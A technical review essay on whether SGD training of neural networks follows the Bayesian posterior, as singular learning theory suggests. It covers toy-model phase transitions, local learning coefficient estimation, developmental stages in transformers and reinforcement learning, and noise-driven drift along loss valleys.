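A square represents four inputs and ignores the other two. For an ignored input, the network can output either zero or a constant 1/12. The constant gives a slightly lower loss because it equals the input's average value, since each input is active one time in six and averages ½ when active. A corner of the square can also become inactive if a large negative bias keeps its output at zero. This raises the loss because the network represents one fewer input, and lowers the LLC because small movements of that corner no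 longer affect the output.

Chen and colleagues predicted when the posterior would move from the pentagon to the hexagon by setting their free energies equal:

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

The left side is the hexagon's advantage in loss, and 1.5 is the difference in λ. The constant 2.75 comes from the standard Gaussian prior, whose density is about 16 times lower at the hexagon's larger weights than at the pentagon's. The solution is n ≈ 601. Without the constant it would be about 445, so the prior has a noticeable effect even in this small model. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, using ten data sets for each value of n, the hexagon overtook the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples.

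The likelihood printed in the paper uses half the squared error, but the loss values in the calculation use the full squared error. Halving the loss would move the predicted crossover to about 1,300, so the agreement holds only if the sampler also used the full squared error.

Chen and colleagues ran SGD on 1,000 examples with a learning rate of 0.005 and batches of 20. They started one set of 30 runs close to a square, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, and trained for 4,500 epochs. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the catalogued critical points, and when it dropped, the estimated LLC rose, a pattern they call opposing staircases. Fewer than ten of these runs had such a transition. In another experiment, they started 400 runs from posterior samples at n = 100 and again found plateaus at the catalogued losses.

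These starting points make the result less general, because neither experiment shows that ordinary random initial weights lead to the same sequence. Chen and colleagues chose to start near a square because this makes SGD likely to visit high-loss critical points. The posterior samples at n = 100 are already the result of Bayesian learning from a small data set.

The table compares three transitions. The rise in λ for the square is an estimate, and the predicted n for the middle row comes from applying the same formula to the published values.

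| Transition | Fall in loss | Rise in λ | Predicted n | Seen during SGD? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one constant output → pentagon | 0.0354 | 2 | 380 | Yes |
| Pentagon → pentagon with a positive sixth bias | 0.0069 | 1.5 | about 1,600 | Yes |
| Pentagon → hexagon | 0.0206 | 1.5 | 601 | No |

The posterior moves from the pentagon to the hexagon, but Chen and colleagues never saw SGD do so. They suggest that the two regions may be far apart or separated by a high barrier, or that the move may be very unlikely at each step.

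SGD moved from the pentagon to its variant with only 1,000 examples. At that sample size, the formula makes the original pentagon about 30 times more probable than the variant, and the hexagon more probable than either. SGD therefore moved to a solution with lower loss but lower posterior probability given the same data. The posterior may show which transitions are possible, but in this case it does not correctly predict which solution SGD moves to with the amount of data used.

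### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that every transition during training has a Bayesian antecedent. If SGD moves from the neighbourhood of critical point A to that of critical point B without stopping at another critical point, then there should be some sample size at which the posterior switches from giving more probability to A's neighbourhood to giving more to B's. Neither neighbourhood has to hold most of the posterior.

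The hypothesis does not require every change in the posterior's preference to have a matching transition in training, so the missing transition from pentagon to hexagon does not refute it. A training transition from A to B would refute it if the posterior never changed its preference from A to B.

To see what this requires, let ΔL be the change in loss from A to B, Δλ the change in the LLC and Δc the change in the remaining constants. The posterior's preference changes where

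nΔL + Δλ log n + Δc = 0

SGD transitions normally lower the loss, so ΔL is negative. If the constants cancel, the posterior can switch from A to B at large n only if the LLC rises (Δλ > 0). Otherwise B has lower loss and no higher complexity, so the posterior favors B at every sample size. A large positive Δc, which means B's region is less probable under the prior, can change this conclusion.

Chen and colleagues list eight transitions they saw during training, and the estimated LLC rises in all of them. After plotting the free energies, including the prior's contribution, they conclude that six probably have antecedents. The other two cases are inconclusive. Both involve squares with at least two inactive corners, and one goes from three inactive corners to two. These transitions would occur at such low n that small errors in λ or the constants could remove them, and the free energy formula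 may not describe the posterior there.

The support for the other six is also indirect. In the six-input model, sampling most clearly confirmed the transition from pentagon to hexagon, which SGD was not seen to make. Below about 400 examples, many posterior samples lie far from any known critical point, and the classification becomes unreliable. The evidence for the antecedents of the transitions between squares therefore comes from calculated free energies, and mostly from estimated values of λ.

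A sequence of transitions is a stricter test. If the constants cancel, the crossover occurs where n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL. Later transitions in the posterior must therefore lower the loss by less for each unit increase in λ. In the table, the move from square to pentagon lowers the loss by about 0.018 per unit, and the next move seen in training lowers it by about 0.005. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in the other sequences, so the order of SGD's transitions agreed with the posterior's, although the amounts of data did not.

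Opposing staircases alone are weaker evidence for a Bayesian connection. Any method that lowers the loss will pass critical points in order of decreasing loss. If the better solutions constrain more of the weights, as the pentagon does compared with most squares, the LLC will rise whether or not the posterior is involved. Chen and colleagues compare their results with deep linear networks, where gradient descent learns one component of the data after another. The posterior adds to this explanation only when it predicts which transitions will occur or in what order.

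### Measuring the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can derive the LLC of a large network by hand, so tests beyond the toy model depend on an estimator that Lau and colleagues developed. One takes a checkpoint w*, the weights saved at some point during training, and defines a posterior localised around it:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The last term is a Gaussian prior centred on the checkpoint. A larger γ keeps the samples closer to it. One then runs SGLD, the Langevin method that uses minibatch gradients and added noise, starting at w*. The estimate compares the average loss of the samples with the loss at the checkpoint:

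λ̂(w*) = nβ (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*))

If many nearby weights have almost the same loss, the average rises little and the estimate is small. The formula uses the relation described earlier between λ and how much the average loss rises with temperature.

A single direction with curvature h shows how the settings affect the result. Ignoring sampling error, it contributes

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ)

to the estimate. With n = 1,000, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, a direction with curvature 1 contributes 0.497, which is almost the full ½. A direction with curvature 0.001 contributes only 0.063, although its exact contribution to λ is also ½. The estimator therefore roughly counts the directions whose curvature is above γ/(nβ), a threshold that the researcher sets. Comparisons between checkpoints can still be informative if the settings stay fixed, but the absolute values need more caution.

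The theory also defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and most checkpoints are not minima. The estimate can be negative if SGLD finds a lower loss nearby. With their standard settings, Chen and colleagues obtained negative values for their most degenerate squares, although the squares still appeared in the right order. They could correct the values by adjusting the sampler's step size, but they could not choose the right step size in advance for a trajectory they could not predict. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports stable estimates throughout training when γ is large enough. SGLD must also sample the small region well, and it is not guaranteed to converge.

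The estimator relies on SGD only to supply the checkpoint, and any other training method could do that. It does not assume that the checkpoint is a typical posterior sample, or that further training would move the weights as SGLD does. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, call the localised posterior a "local Bayesian model" and use it to study the network at that checkpoint.

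Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict patterns of occupied sites on a 16 × 16 grid. Each pattern had to contain a connected path of occupied sites from bottom to top. Samples from the localised posterior suggested that the network would learn this rule more easily from patterns with a lower density of occupied sites. They then retrained the network on data weighted towards low or high densities, and it did learn faster from the low-density data.

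In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use a similar distribution to find inputs that a network handles in similar ways. They trained a transformer on modular addition and modular division and measured how the losses on different examples varied together over the sampled weights. Losses on examples from the same task often varied together, while losses on examples from different tasks hardly did. Both experiments are evidence that a localised posterior contains useful information about a trained network. Neither compares how often SGD and the full posterior arrive at that network, so neither supports the stronger claims about sampling.

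### Stages in transformers

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and was trained to work out a linear rule from examples in its input and apply it to a new case. This is a form of in-context learning, in which a network uses information in its current input without changing its weights.

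They used plateaus in the LLC curve to divide each run into five stages, then looked for changes in the network during each stage. The table lists the eight stages in which they found significant changes.

| Model | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Uses token positions and learns common short sequences |
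| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Develops heads that attend to the previous token; the LLC falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Completes a circuit that finds and continues repeated sequences |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Handles unusually large inputs less well; the LLC falls |
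| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | Continues this decline as more weights go to zero; the LLC falls |

By the end of the first stage, the language model's predictions were within 0.3 nats (units of information) of the best match to the frequencies of token pairs. In the regression model, the average squared prediction fell to about 0.1, below the noise variance of 0.125. The model had learned to predict roughly zero, which is the best prediction that ignores the examples.

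Eight of the ten stages coincide with recognisable changes, which is good evidence that the LLC detects something real about training. Runs with other random seeds had similar divisions. In the regression model, measures based on the Hessian did not show the same clear boundaries. However, Hoogland and colleagues searched for changes after drawing the boundaries, and a network changes in many ways over thousands of steps. Despite the word "drives" in their title, they leave causation to future work.

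They also did not sample the global posterior at different values of n. The stages are therefore evidence that the LLC is associated with development, but they do not show that the posterior passes through the same stages.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) made a more specific prediction in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million weights on a similar regression problem, but drew the linear rules from a fixed set of M rules. A network can learn ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules, or it can memorise the M rules and work out which one best explains the examples. Memorisation always gives a lower loss on the training distribution, but its advantage shrinks as M grows. Its LLC should also rise with M, because the network has more rules to store.

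If training time plays the role of n, the free energy formula suggests three cases. With few rules, memorisation has both the lower loss and the lower LLC, so training should go straight to it. With an intermediate number, the network should approach ridge regression before switching to memorisation. With many rules, training should end before the switch happens.

The results broadly followed this pattern. Networks trained on at most 128 rules ended close to memorisation, those trained on at least 362 ended close to ridge regression, and the two trained on 182 and 256 ended in between. For networks trained on 16 to 128 rules, the loss on new rules first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialised. Carroll and colleagues also compared the networks' outputs over training and found that the paths to memorisation bent more strongly towards ridge regression as the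 number of rules increased.

The estimated LLCs partly supported this view. In networks that ended up memorising, the LLC rose with M and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the point where the temporary ridge stage began. The LLC levelled off above M = 32, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect and which may mean that the networks had not fully memorised the larger sets. They took the value for ridge regression from networks that had finished training, not from networks passing through the ridge stage, so the temporary solution may have had a different LLC.

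This is stronger evidence than the staircases, because the explanation predicts how training should change with M. The test is still qualitative. Carroll and colleagues did not calculate the number of steps at which each network should switch, and they assumed that the constants in the free energy cancel. Similar behaviour might also occur if gradient descent learns the general method faster, as other researchers have proposed for a related classification task.

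The networks trained on many rules are harder to interpret. The posterior should eventually move to memorisation for any finite number of rules M, but above the threshold the networks never moved away from ridge regression. They may not have trained for long enough, or they may have lacked the capacity to store so many rules. Carroll and colleagues also consider that SGD may differ from the posterior here, but reach no firm conclusion.

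### Stages in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a network to choose actions that earn reward, so there are no correct answers from which to calculate an ordinary likelihood. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace the loss with regret, the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward that the network's policy earns. They weight each parameter setting w by exp(−nGₙ(w)), where Gₙ is the regret estimated from n attempts at the task, and prove a free energy formula for this generalised posterior. A central assumption is that no attempt can earn more than the optimal policy earns on average from the same starting position, which holds if actions have fixed results and the network can express an optimal policy.

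They tested the resulting predictions in a grid of 11 × 11 open squares, where a simulated mouse must reach a piece of cheese. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of attempts. In the other 60%, it was equally likely to be in any square. The network was convolutional, and the training method increased the probability of actions that led to more reward. Many runs passed through three phases. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the LLC over 25 networks.

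| Policy | Average LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left with equal probability | 28.42 | 5.65 |
| Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese when possible | 126.17 | 47.04 |
| Heads for the cheese wherever it is | 328.69 | 85.21 |

As Elliott and colleagues had predicted, regret fell and the LLC rose between phases, both sharply and by large amounts compared with the variation between networks. But Elliott and colleagues chose the settings for this comparison because those settings produced the highest proportion of runs with two transitions. With other settings, some runs went directly from the first policy to the third, and with two combinations of settings, every run did. The three-phase sequence therefore depends on the task, but skipping a phase does not contradict the prediction that lower regret will come with a higher LLC.

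Elliott and colleagues match n to the number of attempts the network has seen, but acknowledge that no one has formally characterised the relation between their posterior and the endpoints of SGD. As in the transformer experiments, they measured the LLC around individual checkpoints and did not sample the global posterior to check whether it makes the same transitions.

### When the LLC falls

The LLC sometimes falls during training, as it did in one stage of Hoogland and colleagues' language model and two stages of their regression model. It also fell gradually during the third phase of every run that Elliott and colleagues studied. Whether these cases count against the antecedent hypothesis depends on whether the network is moving to a different region or within the same one.

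The reinforcement learning case probably does not count against the hypothesis. The policy and its regret barely changed while the LLC fell, so the weights seem to have drifted towards a more degenerate way of computing the same policy. If the earlier and later weights belong to one region, there was no transition between regions and the hypothesis does not apply, since the region's free energy is already based on its most degenerate optimum. The drift still shows that SGD first reached a part of the region that the posterior would not favour at large n.

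The regression model is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its performance on typical inputs kept improving while the LLC fell, and its behaviour on large inputs changed. Many weights in its normalisation layers also went to zero, which Hoogland and colleagues think explains part of the fall. If this was a move between regions, the later region had a lower loss and a lower LLC. The leading terms of the free energy are then lower for the later region at every n, so the posterior should never have put more mass on the earlier one.

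The constants could still make the hypothesis true, but they might have to be large. Suppose the loss falls by 0.001 and the LLC by 10. For the posterior to switch from the earlier region to the later one at n = 10,000, the constants would have to favour the earlier region by about 102, or a factor of e¹⁰² in probability. In the toy model, the prior's contribution differed by only 2.75 between the pentagon and the hexagon. A transformer has far more weights, so much larger differences are possible, but no one has measured them for these stages.

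The falling stages therefore count against the simple rule that training moves from low to high complexity, and more tentatively against the antecedent hypothesis. This evidence does not refute the hypothesis, because Hoogland and colleagues did not show that their stage boundaries correspond to separate critical points. They call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem. Carroll and colleagues say the simple rule also fails to cover grokking, in which a network replaces a memorised solution with a simpler general one, and they too suggest that the explanation may lie in the lower-order terms.

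## The view that training follows its own rules in flat directions

The posterior favours singular points because more of the weights around them fit the data almost as well. SGD follows the gradient on one batch at a time without computing this volume, and the average gradient is zero along a valley of equally good solutions. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, writes that there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to favour singular solutions, but notes growing experimental evidence that it does.

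Explaining that evidence without assuming a posterior requires finding what moves the weights once the loss is close to its minimum. This depends on the noise, because different kinds of noise can leave the weights in different places on the same loss surface. The amount of data may not affect where they end up.

### Two weights whose product must be zero

The two-weight product, a model that outputs w₁w₂, is simple enough to use for comparing every procedure. All n training labels are 0, the likelihood has noise variance 1, and the prior and the starting weights both have distribution N(0, I). The solutions are the two axes. As shown earlier, λ is ½ everywhere on them, and the origin is more singular only because its multiplicity is 2. The figures below come from calculations made for this report, not from a published experiment. They give the probability that the weights lie in the square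 where |w₁| and |w₂| are both below 0.5, which contains 15% of the starting weights.

The posterior density is proportional to exp(−(w₁² + w₂²)/2 − nw₁²w₂²/2). For a fixed w₁ this is a Gaussian in w₂ with variance 1/(1 + nw₁²), so integrating over w₂ gives

p(w₁) ∝ e^(−w₁²/2) / √(1 + nw₁²)

The valley of good solutions narrows with distance from the origin, so the density falls roughly as 1/|w₁|. The square contains 47% of the posterior at n = 100, 70% at n = 10,000 and 79% at n = 1,000,000.

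Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On this loss it follows

dw₁/dt = −w₁w₂², dw₂/dt = −w₁²w₂

Both w₁² and w₂² therefore fall at the rate 2w₁²w₂², so their difference w₁² − w₂² never changes. Training that starts at (2, 1) ends at (√3, 0), or about (1.73, 0). *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derives such conserved quantities from symmetries of the network. The symmetry here is the exchange of scale between w₁ and w₂ noted earlier.

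A run ends in the square if w₁² − w₂² was between −0.25 and 0.25 at the start. This difference equals (w₁ + w₂)(w₁ − w₂), which is twice the product of two independent standard Gaussians, so the probability of ending in the square is about 25%. This probability is the same for a hundred examples or a million, because more examples sharpen the posterior but do not change the average loss.

SGD takes finite steps. Let g be the residual on the batch, meaning w₁w₂ minus the batch's average label. One step gives

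w₁′ = w₁ − ηgw₂, w₂′ = w₂ − ηgw₁

When we square both and subtract, the terms in ηg cancel, leaving

w₁′² − w₂′² = (1 − η²g²)(w₁² − w₂²)

This is exact. As long as ηg is small, every step with a nonzero residual brings w₁² and w₂² closer together, and the only solution where they are equal is the origin. SGD therefore drifts towards the singular point, but only while residuals remain. If every label is exactly 0, the residual disappears as the model learns. At a learning rate of 0.01, a run from (2, 1) reduces w₁² − w₂² only from 3 to about 2.985, and the share of runs ending in the square stays at about 25%.

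Now suppose that each label receives fresh random noise of variance σ² whenever SGD uses it. The average label in a batch of B then has variance σ²/B, so g² averages about σ²/B even at a perfect solution. Shrinking w₁² − w₂² by a factor of e takes about

B/(η²σ²) steps

With η = 0.01, B = 10 and σ = 1, this is 100,000 steps. The share of runs in the square passes the posterior's value for n = 100 after about 100,000 steps, for n = 10,000 after about 180,000, and for n = 1,000,000 after about 210,000. The share then keeps rising towards 100%.

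Contradictory labels in ordinary training data can also supply the noise, because the residuals do not vanish if the model cannot fit every label. A network large enough to memorise every label eventually loses this source of motion.

Langevin noise acts equally on both weights and gives a third result. Near the w₁ axis, w₂ quickly settles into a Gaussian with variance of about 1/(nw₁²). The gradient pushes w₁ at the rate −nw₁w₂², which averages −1/w₁, so when n is large

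dw₁ ≈ −(1/w₁) dt + √2 dB

The prior adds a further pull of −w₁, which is negligible near the origin, where the other pull grows without limit. Larsson obtains the same equation heuristically for a loss of this form. In the limit of infinite n, the weights reach the origin and stay there. At finite n they can leave again, because their long-run distribution must be the posterior, which still has about a fifth of its probability outside the square at a million examples.

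| Procedure | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, and Langevin dynamics in the long run | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Gradient flow, and SGD without label noise | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| SGD with label noise, 100,000 steps | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| SGD with label noise, 1,000,000 steps | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

SGD therefore matches the posterior at a given sample size only when the learning rate, batch size and stopping time happen to produce a match. A mismatch is harmless in this model, because every point on the axes computes the same function. It matters in larger models, where points in one valley can give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on other inputs.

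### What Langevin noise does in general

Larsson's main result extends the last calculation to any non-negative analytic loss V. The weights start at a point with zero loss and follow Langevin dynamics with a large inverse temperature β, so they stay close to the zero-loss set. Larsson divides this set into strata whose points share the same λ and multiplicity m. A stratum is deeper if its λ is smaller, or if its λ is the same and its m is larger.

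The loss w₁⁴w₂² has two strata, the lines w₂ = 0 and w₁ = 0, which differ in λ. On the line w₂ = 0, λ is ½ and the noise produces a pull of −2/w₁ towards the point where the lines cross. On the line w₁ = 0, λ is ¼ and the pull is only −1/(2w₂). By Larsson's heuristic, weights that start on the first line reach the crossing, enter the second line and never return to the first. The pull on the second line repeatedly brings them back to the crossing but is too weak to keep them there.

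The theorem describes the motion through its Dirichlet form, which determines the process. For two functions f and h of the weights, the form is the integral of ∇f · ∇h weighted by e^(−βV). Larsson considers functions that vary only along one stratum and vanish near all deeper ones. For these functions, the form multiplied by β^λ (log β)^(1−m) converges as β grows, and the limit describes a continuous random motion on the stratum. Within the region under study, that motion can leave its stratum only by hitting a deeper one. The weights should therefore move through increasingly singular strata until they reach the deepest one connected to their starting point by zero-loss paths.

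That endpoint can differ from where the posterior concentrates, because with enough data this is the deepest stratum anywhere, even if no zero-loss path reaches it.

Larsson does not prove that the weights themselves converge to this limiting motion, or that the motions on separate strata join into a single process. The theorem also requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks, and it uses the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's theory concerns the loss on unlimited data. The most serious restriction for SGD is that the noise must be equally strong in every direction. Larsson notes that these methods do not cover noise proportional to the Hessian, a case of particular interest. The theorem is good support for the idea that SGLD moves towards singular points, but it does not show whether SGD does too. In the two-weight model, SGD without label noise hardly moves towards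 the singular point.

### Where SGD sticks

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, by Guillaume Corlouer and Nicolas Macé, tests how SGD behaves on losses of this kind. Their models output Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial in one or two weights and the input x is a standard Gaussian. The labels are pure noise with variance 1, so the best models have Q(w) = 0 and the excess loss is proportional to Q². The main experiments use batches of 20 and a learning rate of 0.01.

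At a solution in these models, the gradient on one example is −xy∇Q, which has covariance ∇Q∇Qᵀ. The Hessian of ½Q² there is also ∇Q∇Qᵀ, so the gradient noise is proportional to the curvature, and directions with no curvature have no noise.

In the first two-dimensional landscape, Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁ and the solutions are the line w₁ = 0. On this line ∇Q is (w₂², 0), so each batch pushes the weights off the line, where the gradient also has a component towards the origin. The weights zigzag along the line towards the origin, which is the most singular point, as one would expect from the posterior. They slow down as they approach it because both the curvature and the noise vanish there. After 5,000 steps, the distribution of 1,000 runs still did not match the posterior. Corlouer and Macé conjecture that both distributions would end up entirely at the origin given unlimited time.

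The second landscape has Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁², with the same line of solutions. Both ∇Q and the gradient on every batch are zero everywhere on the line. Slightly away from the line, a step changes w₂ in proportion to w₁², which soon becomes negligible. In the experiments, the runs approached the line and then kept a constant distance from the origin, even though there was no barrier along the line.

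| Q | λ on the line | λ at the origin | Posterior density along the line | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁² + w₂²)w₁ | 1/2 | 1/3 | falls as 1/w₂² | moves towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)w₁² | 1/4 | 1/4, with m = 2 | falls as 1/\|w₂\| | stays where it reaches the line |

The values in the table follow from the zeta function in the earlier section and correct one error in the post. Corlouer and Macé treat the two-dimensional origin as having a different learning coefficient from the line in both cases, but in the second case only the multiplicity differs. The posterior's bias toward the origin is therefore much weaker in that case and grows only logarithmically with n. The posterior still differs from SGD, because it slowly concentrates at the origin while SGD shows no sign of moving toward it.

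The word "sticky" in the title therefore doesn't apply to every degenerate direction without noise. In the first landscape, the direction along the line is also degenerate and receives no noise, yet SGD moves along it because noise in the other, curved direction keeps pushing it off the line. SGD gets stuck when there is no curved direction with noise.

Corlouer and Macé also ran SGD on losses with two separate minima. In one case, with Q = (w + 1.8)(w − 1.8)², the loss has a regular minimum at −1.8 with λ = ½ and a degenerate one at 1.8 with λ = ¼. Almost all of 10,000 runs ended at the degenerate minimum within 500 steps. They describe this as qualitatively consistent with the posterior, which also concentrates there.

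Step size probably explains the escape better than volume does. Gradient descent cannot settle in a quadratic bowl if the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. At the regular minimum this product is about 3.4 if the loss is Q² and about 1.7 if it is ½Q² (the post uses both conventions), so the minimum was either unstable or close to unstable. This also fits the post's finding that moving the two minima further apart made escape easier, even though it raised the barrier between them. Moving them apart also made the regular minimum steeper, which makes it less stable at a given learning rate. Batch size had only a small effect.

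Their other one-dimensional loss has two degenerate minima, with λ = 1/6 and λ = 1/4. No run escaped from the less degenerate one (λ = 1/4). More runs finished at the more degenerate minimum, but only because more had started in its wider basin. The posterior, by contrast, eventually puts all its probability on the more degenerate minimum.

These models have at most two weights and are linear in the input, and Corlouer and Macé acknowledge that they are very different from real networks. Still, the results show that a lower λ is not enough to attract SGD, even when there is no barrier in its path.

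### Drift along a valley

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain in general how noise across a valley can move the weights along it. SGD with a small learning rate first follows gradient descent down to the set of minima. Noise then makes the weights fluctuate quickly from side to side. If the valley narrows towards one end, its walls get steeper in that direction, so the average gradient step during these fluctuations has a small component towards the wider end. No gradient along the valley floor opposes this drift, so it accumulates.

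The resulting speed is of order η² per step, so the weights take about 1/η² steps to travel a noticeable distance, or a million steps when the learning rate η is 0.001. Li and colleagues prove that over this period SGD converges to a specific random motion along the valley as η goes to 0. The loss and the noise covariance together determine that motion.

If the noise comes from fresh label noise, its covariance is a constant c times the Hessian H, and the random part disappears. The weights simply slide along the valley in the direction that lowers the sum of the curvatures, tr(H):

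dw/ds = −¼ c ∇tr(H), with s = η²t

where t counts steps and the gradient is taken along the valley. In the two-weight product, tr(H) is w₁² at a point on the first axis and c is σ²/B. The equation then implies that w₁² shrinks by a factor of e in B/(η²σ²) steps, in agreement with the exact calculation. It also shows why the first landscape of Corlouer and Macé looked so slow. From w₂ = 1, a run would need somewhere between 75,000 and 300,000 steps to halve its distance from the origin, depending on which convention for the loss they used, so 5,000 steps show only the beginning.

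Noise of equal strength in every direction produces a different drift, which lowers the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero curvatures, or equivalently their product. (Li and colleagues' corollary for this case has a coefficient of ½, but their general theorem gives ¼, which agrees with Larsson's calculation.) The posterior also gives more weight to solutions with a smaller product, because the volume around a solution is inversely proportional to the product's square root.

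The sum and the product of the curvatures can favour different points in a valley. Suppose one point has curvatures of 1 and 1, and another has curvatures of 0.1 and 3. The second point has the smaller product, 0.3 against 1, so the posterior density there is about 1.8 times as high. But label noise favours the first point, which has the smaller sum, 2 against 3.1. SGD can therefore move towards less probable solutions even in a smooth valley where λ is the same at every point.

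The theorem requires the number of curved directions to stay constant along the valley. This condition fails at the origin for the two-weight product, where the one curved direction becomes flat. The theorem therefore describes how training approaches a singular point, but not what happens once it gets there.

Li and colleagues also show that the drift can change what a model learns. They consider a linear model with d inputs, of which only κ matter, and write each coefficient as u² − v². For suitable inputs, the sum of the curvatures is proportional to the sum of all the u² and v². For given coefficients, the sum of the u² and v² is smallest when u or v is zero in every pair, and it then equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Minimising the sum of absolute values is a standard way to find solutions with few nonzero coefficients.

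SGD with label noise can recover the true coefficients from a number of examples proportional to κ log d, starting from almost any weights. Gradient descent without noise, started from very large weights, needs a number proportional to d. With 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, the expected error of this noiseless method is at least 90% of the error from always predicting zero. All these solutions fit the training data, so how well the model generalises here depends on its position in the valley. The recovery guarantee for SGD applies to small learning rates and correspondingly long runs.

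Two other papers support the claim that noise moves weights along degenerate directions. In *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove that gradient noise causes systematic motion along the degenerate directions that certain continuous symmetries create. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) studies invariant sets, which are regions of weight space that SGD cannot leave once inside. The origin of the two-weight product is an invariant set because the gradient there is zero for any labels. In a larger network, a hidden unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero typically keeps them at zero, so the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. The paper gives a sufficient condition for noise to attract SGD towards such sets.

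This partly answers the opening objection. SGD can be biased toward simpler, more degenerate solutions for reasons other than their volume. Whether it reaches them depends on how the noise behaves near them, so λ alone is not enough to predict the outcome.

### Deep linear networks

The two-weight product is the smallest deep linear network, with two layers of width one. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies larger ones. A target matrix generates the labels, and the network has to reproduce that matrix as a product of L weight matrices. Each of the target's singular values corresponds to a separate direction, called a mode. Let w be the network's current strength in a mode whose target singular value is s.

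With two layers and no noise, each mode follows a known equation:

dw/dt = 2(s − w)w

Each mode grows slowly at first, then rapidly, and levels off at s. If every mode starts at 0.01, a mode with s = 4 is half learned at time 0.75, and a mode with s = 1 is half learned at time 2.3. The network therefore learns the strongest modes first and its loss falls in steps, even though training involves neither noise nor a posterior.

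Corlouer and colleagues derive the exact covariance of SGD's noise and show that it has two parts. One is proportional to the square of the remaining error and vanishes once the network matches the target. The other comes from label noise and remains. For a single mode, the strength of the random motion is

(η/B) L² (2(s − w)² + σ²) w^(4(L−1)/L)

where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Without label noise, this is zero before a mode starts growing and again when it is complete. In a four-layer network, it peaks when the mode has reached 60% of its final value. The noise therefore signals that the network is about to finish learning a mode. It changed the timing in the experiments, but SGD still learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent.

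The final distribution also depends on label noise. Without it, all the probability for a mode collapses onto the single value s, which is also where gradient descent ends. With it, the mode's strength has approximately a Gaussian distribution around s, with variance

(η/2B) L σ² s^(2(L−1)/L)

For two layers, s = 1, η = 0.01, B = 10 and σ² = 0.1, this is 0.0001. As in the quadratic case, the learning rate and batch size set the spread, whereas the posterior's spread depends on the number of examples. At the end of training, histograms of the strongest mode showed the expected sharp peak without label noise and a roughly Gaussian spread with it. Corlouer and colleagues suspect that the distribution with label noise would also eventually collapse to a point.

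The continuous-time model is less accurate about the speed of learning. In one comparison, actual SGD took about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the model took about 30.

These results describe the function that the network computes, not where its weights lie among the many that compute the same function. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers, for example, changes the weights but not the function. To obtain a separate equation for each mode, Corlouer and colleagues assume that neighbouring layers are balanced, which in the two-weight product means w₁² = w₂². Gradient flow preserves the difference w₁² − w₂² from the start of training, while label noise slowly removes it. The analysis therefore assumes where SGD ends up in the flat directions instead of deriving it.

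Minibatch noise may matter little when every batch contains new data. Nikhil Vyas and colleagues found that convolutional networks and transformers trained with high noise, then switched to low noise, arrived at the same solution as networks trained with low noise throughout. If this holds widely, the slow drift along valleys may be unimportant for models that see most of their data only once. Those models would still not be Bayesian, because gradient descent without noise also differs from the posterior.

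### Steady states that circulate

Even if SGD settles into an unchanging distribution, the individual weights may keep moving in a consistent direction. In Langevin dynamics at equilibrium, the weights are as likely to make any small movement as its reverse, so there is no net flow, but SGD's noise can break this balance.

Take a quadratic bowl with curvatures of 1 and 3, and suppose that minibatch noise always pushes both weights by the same amount. The noise then acts only along the diagonal, while the gradient pulls the second weight back three times as hard as the first. Solving the covariance equation from the quadratic case gives a Gaussian with variances in the ratio 3 to 1 and a correlation of about 0.87. This distribution is stationary, but the average flow within it is

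dw₁/dt = −3w₁ + 6w₂, dw₂/dt = −2w₁ + 3w₂

These equations describe rotation around the minimum, with one circuit every 2π/√3, or about 3.6, units of time. The distribution of many runs would stay the same over time, even though the runs would circulate on average. If the noise covariance is proportional to the Hessian, as in the earlier quadratic example, this rotation doesn't occur, but the distribution still has the wrong shape for a posterior.

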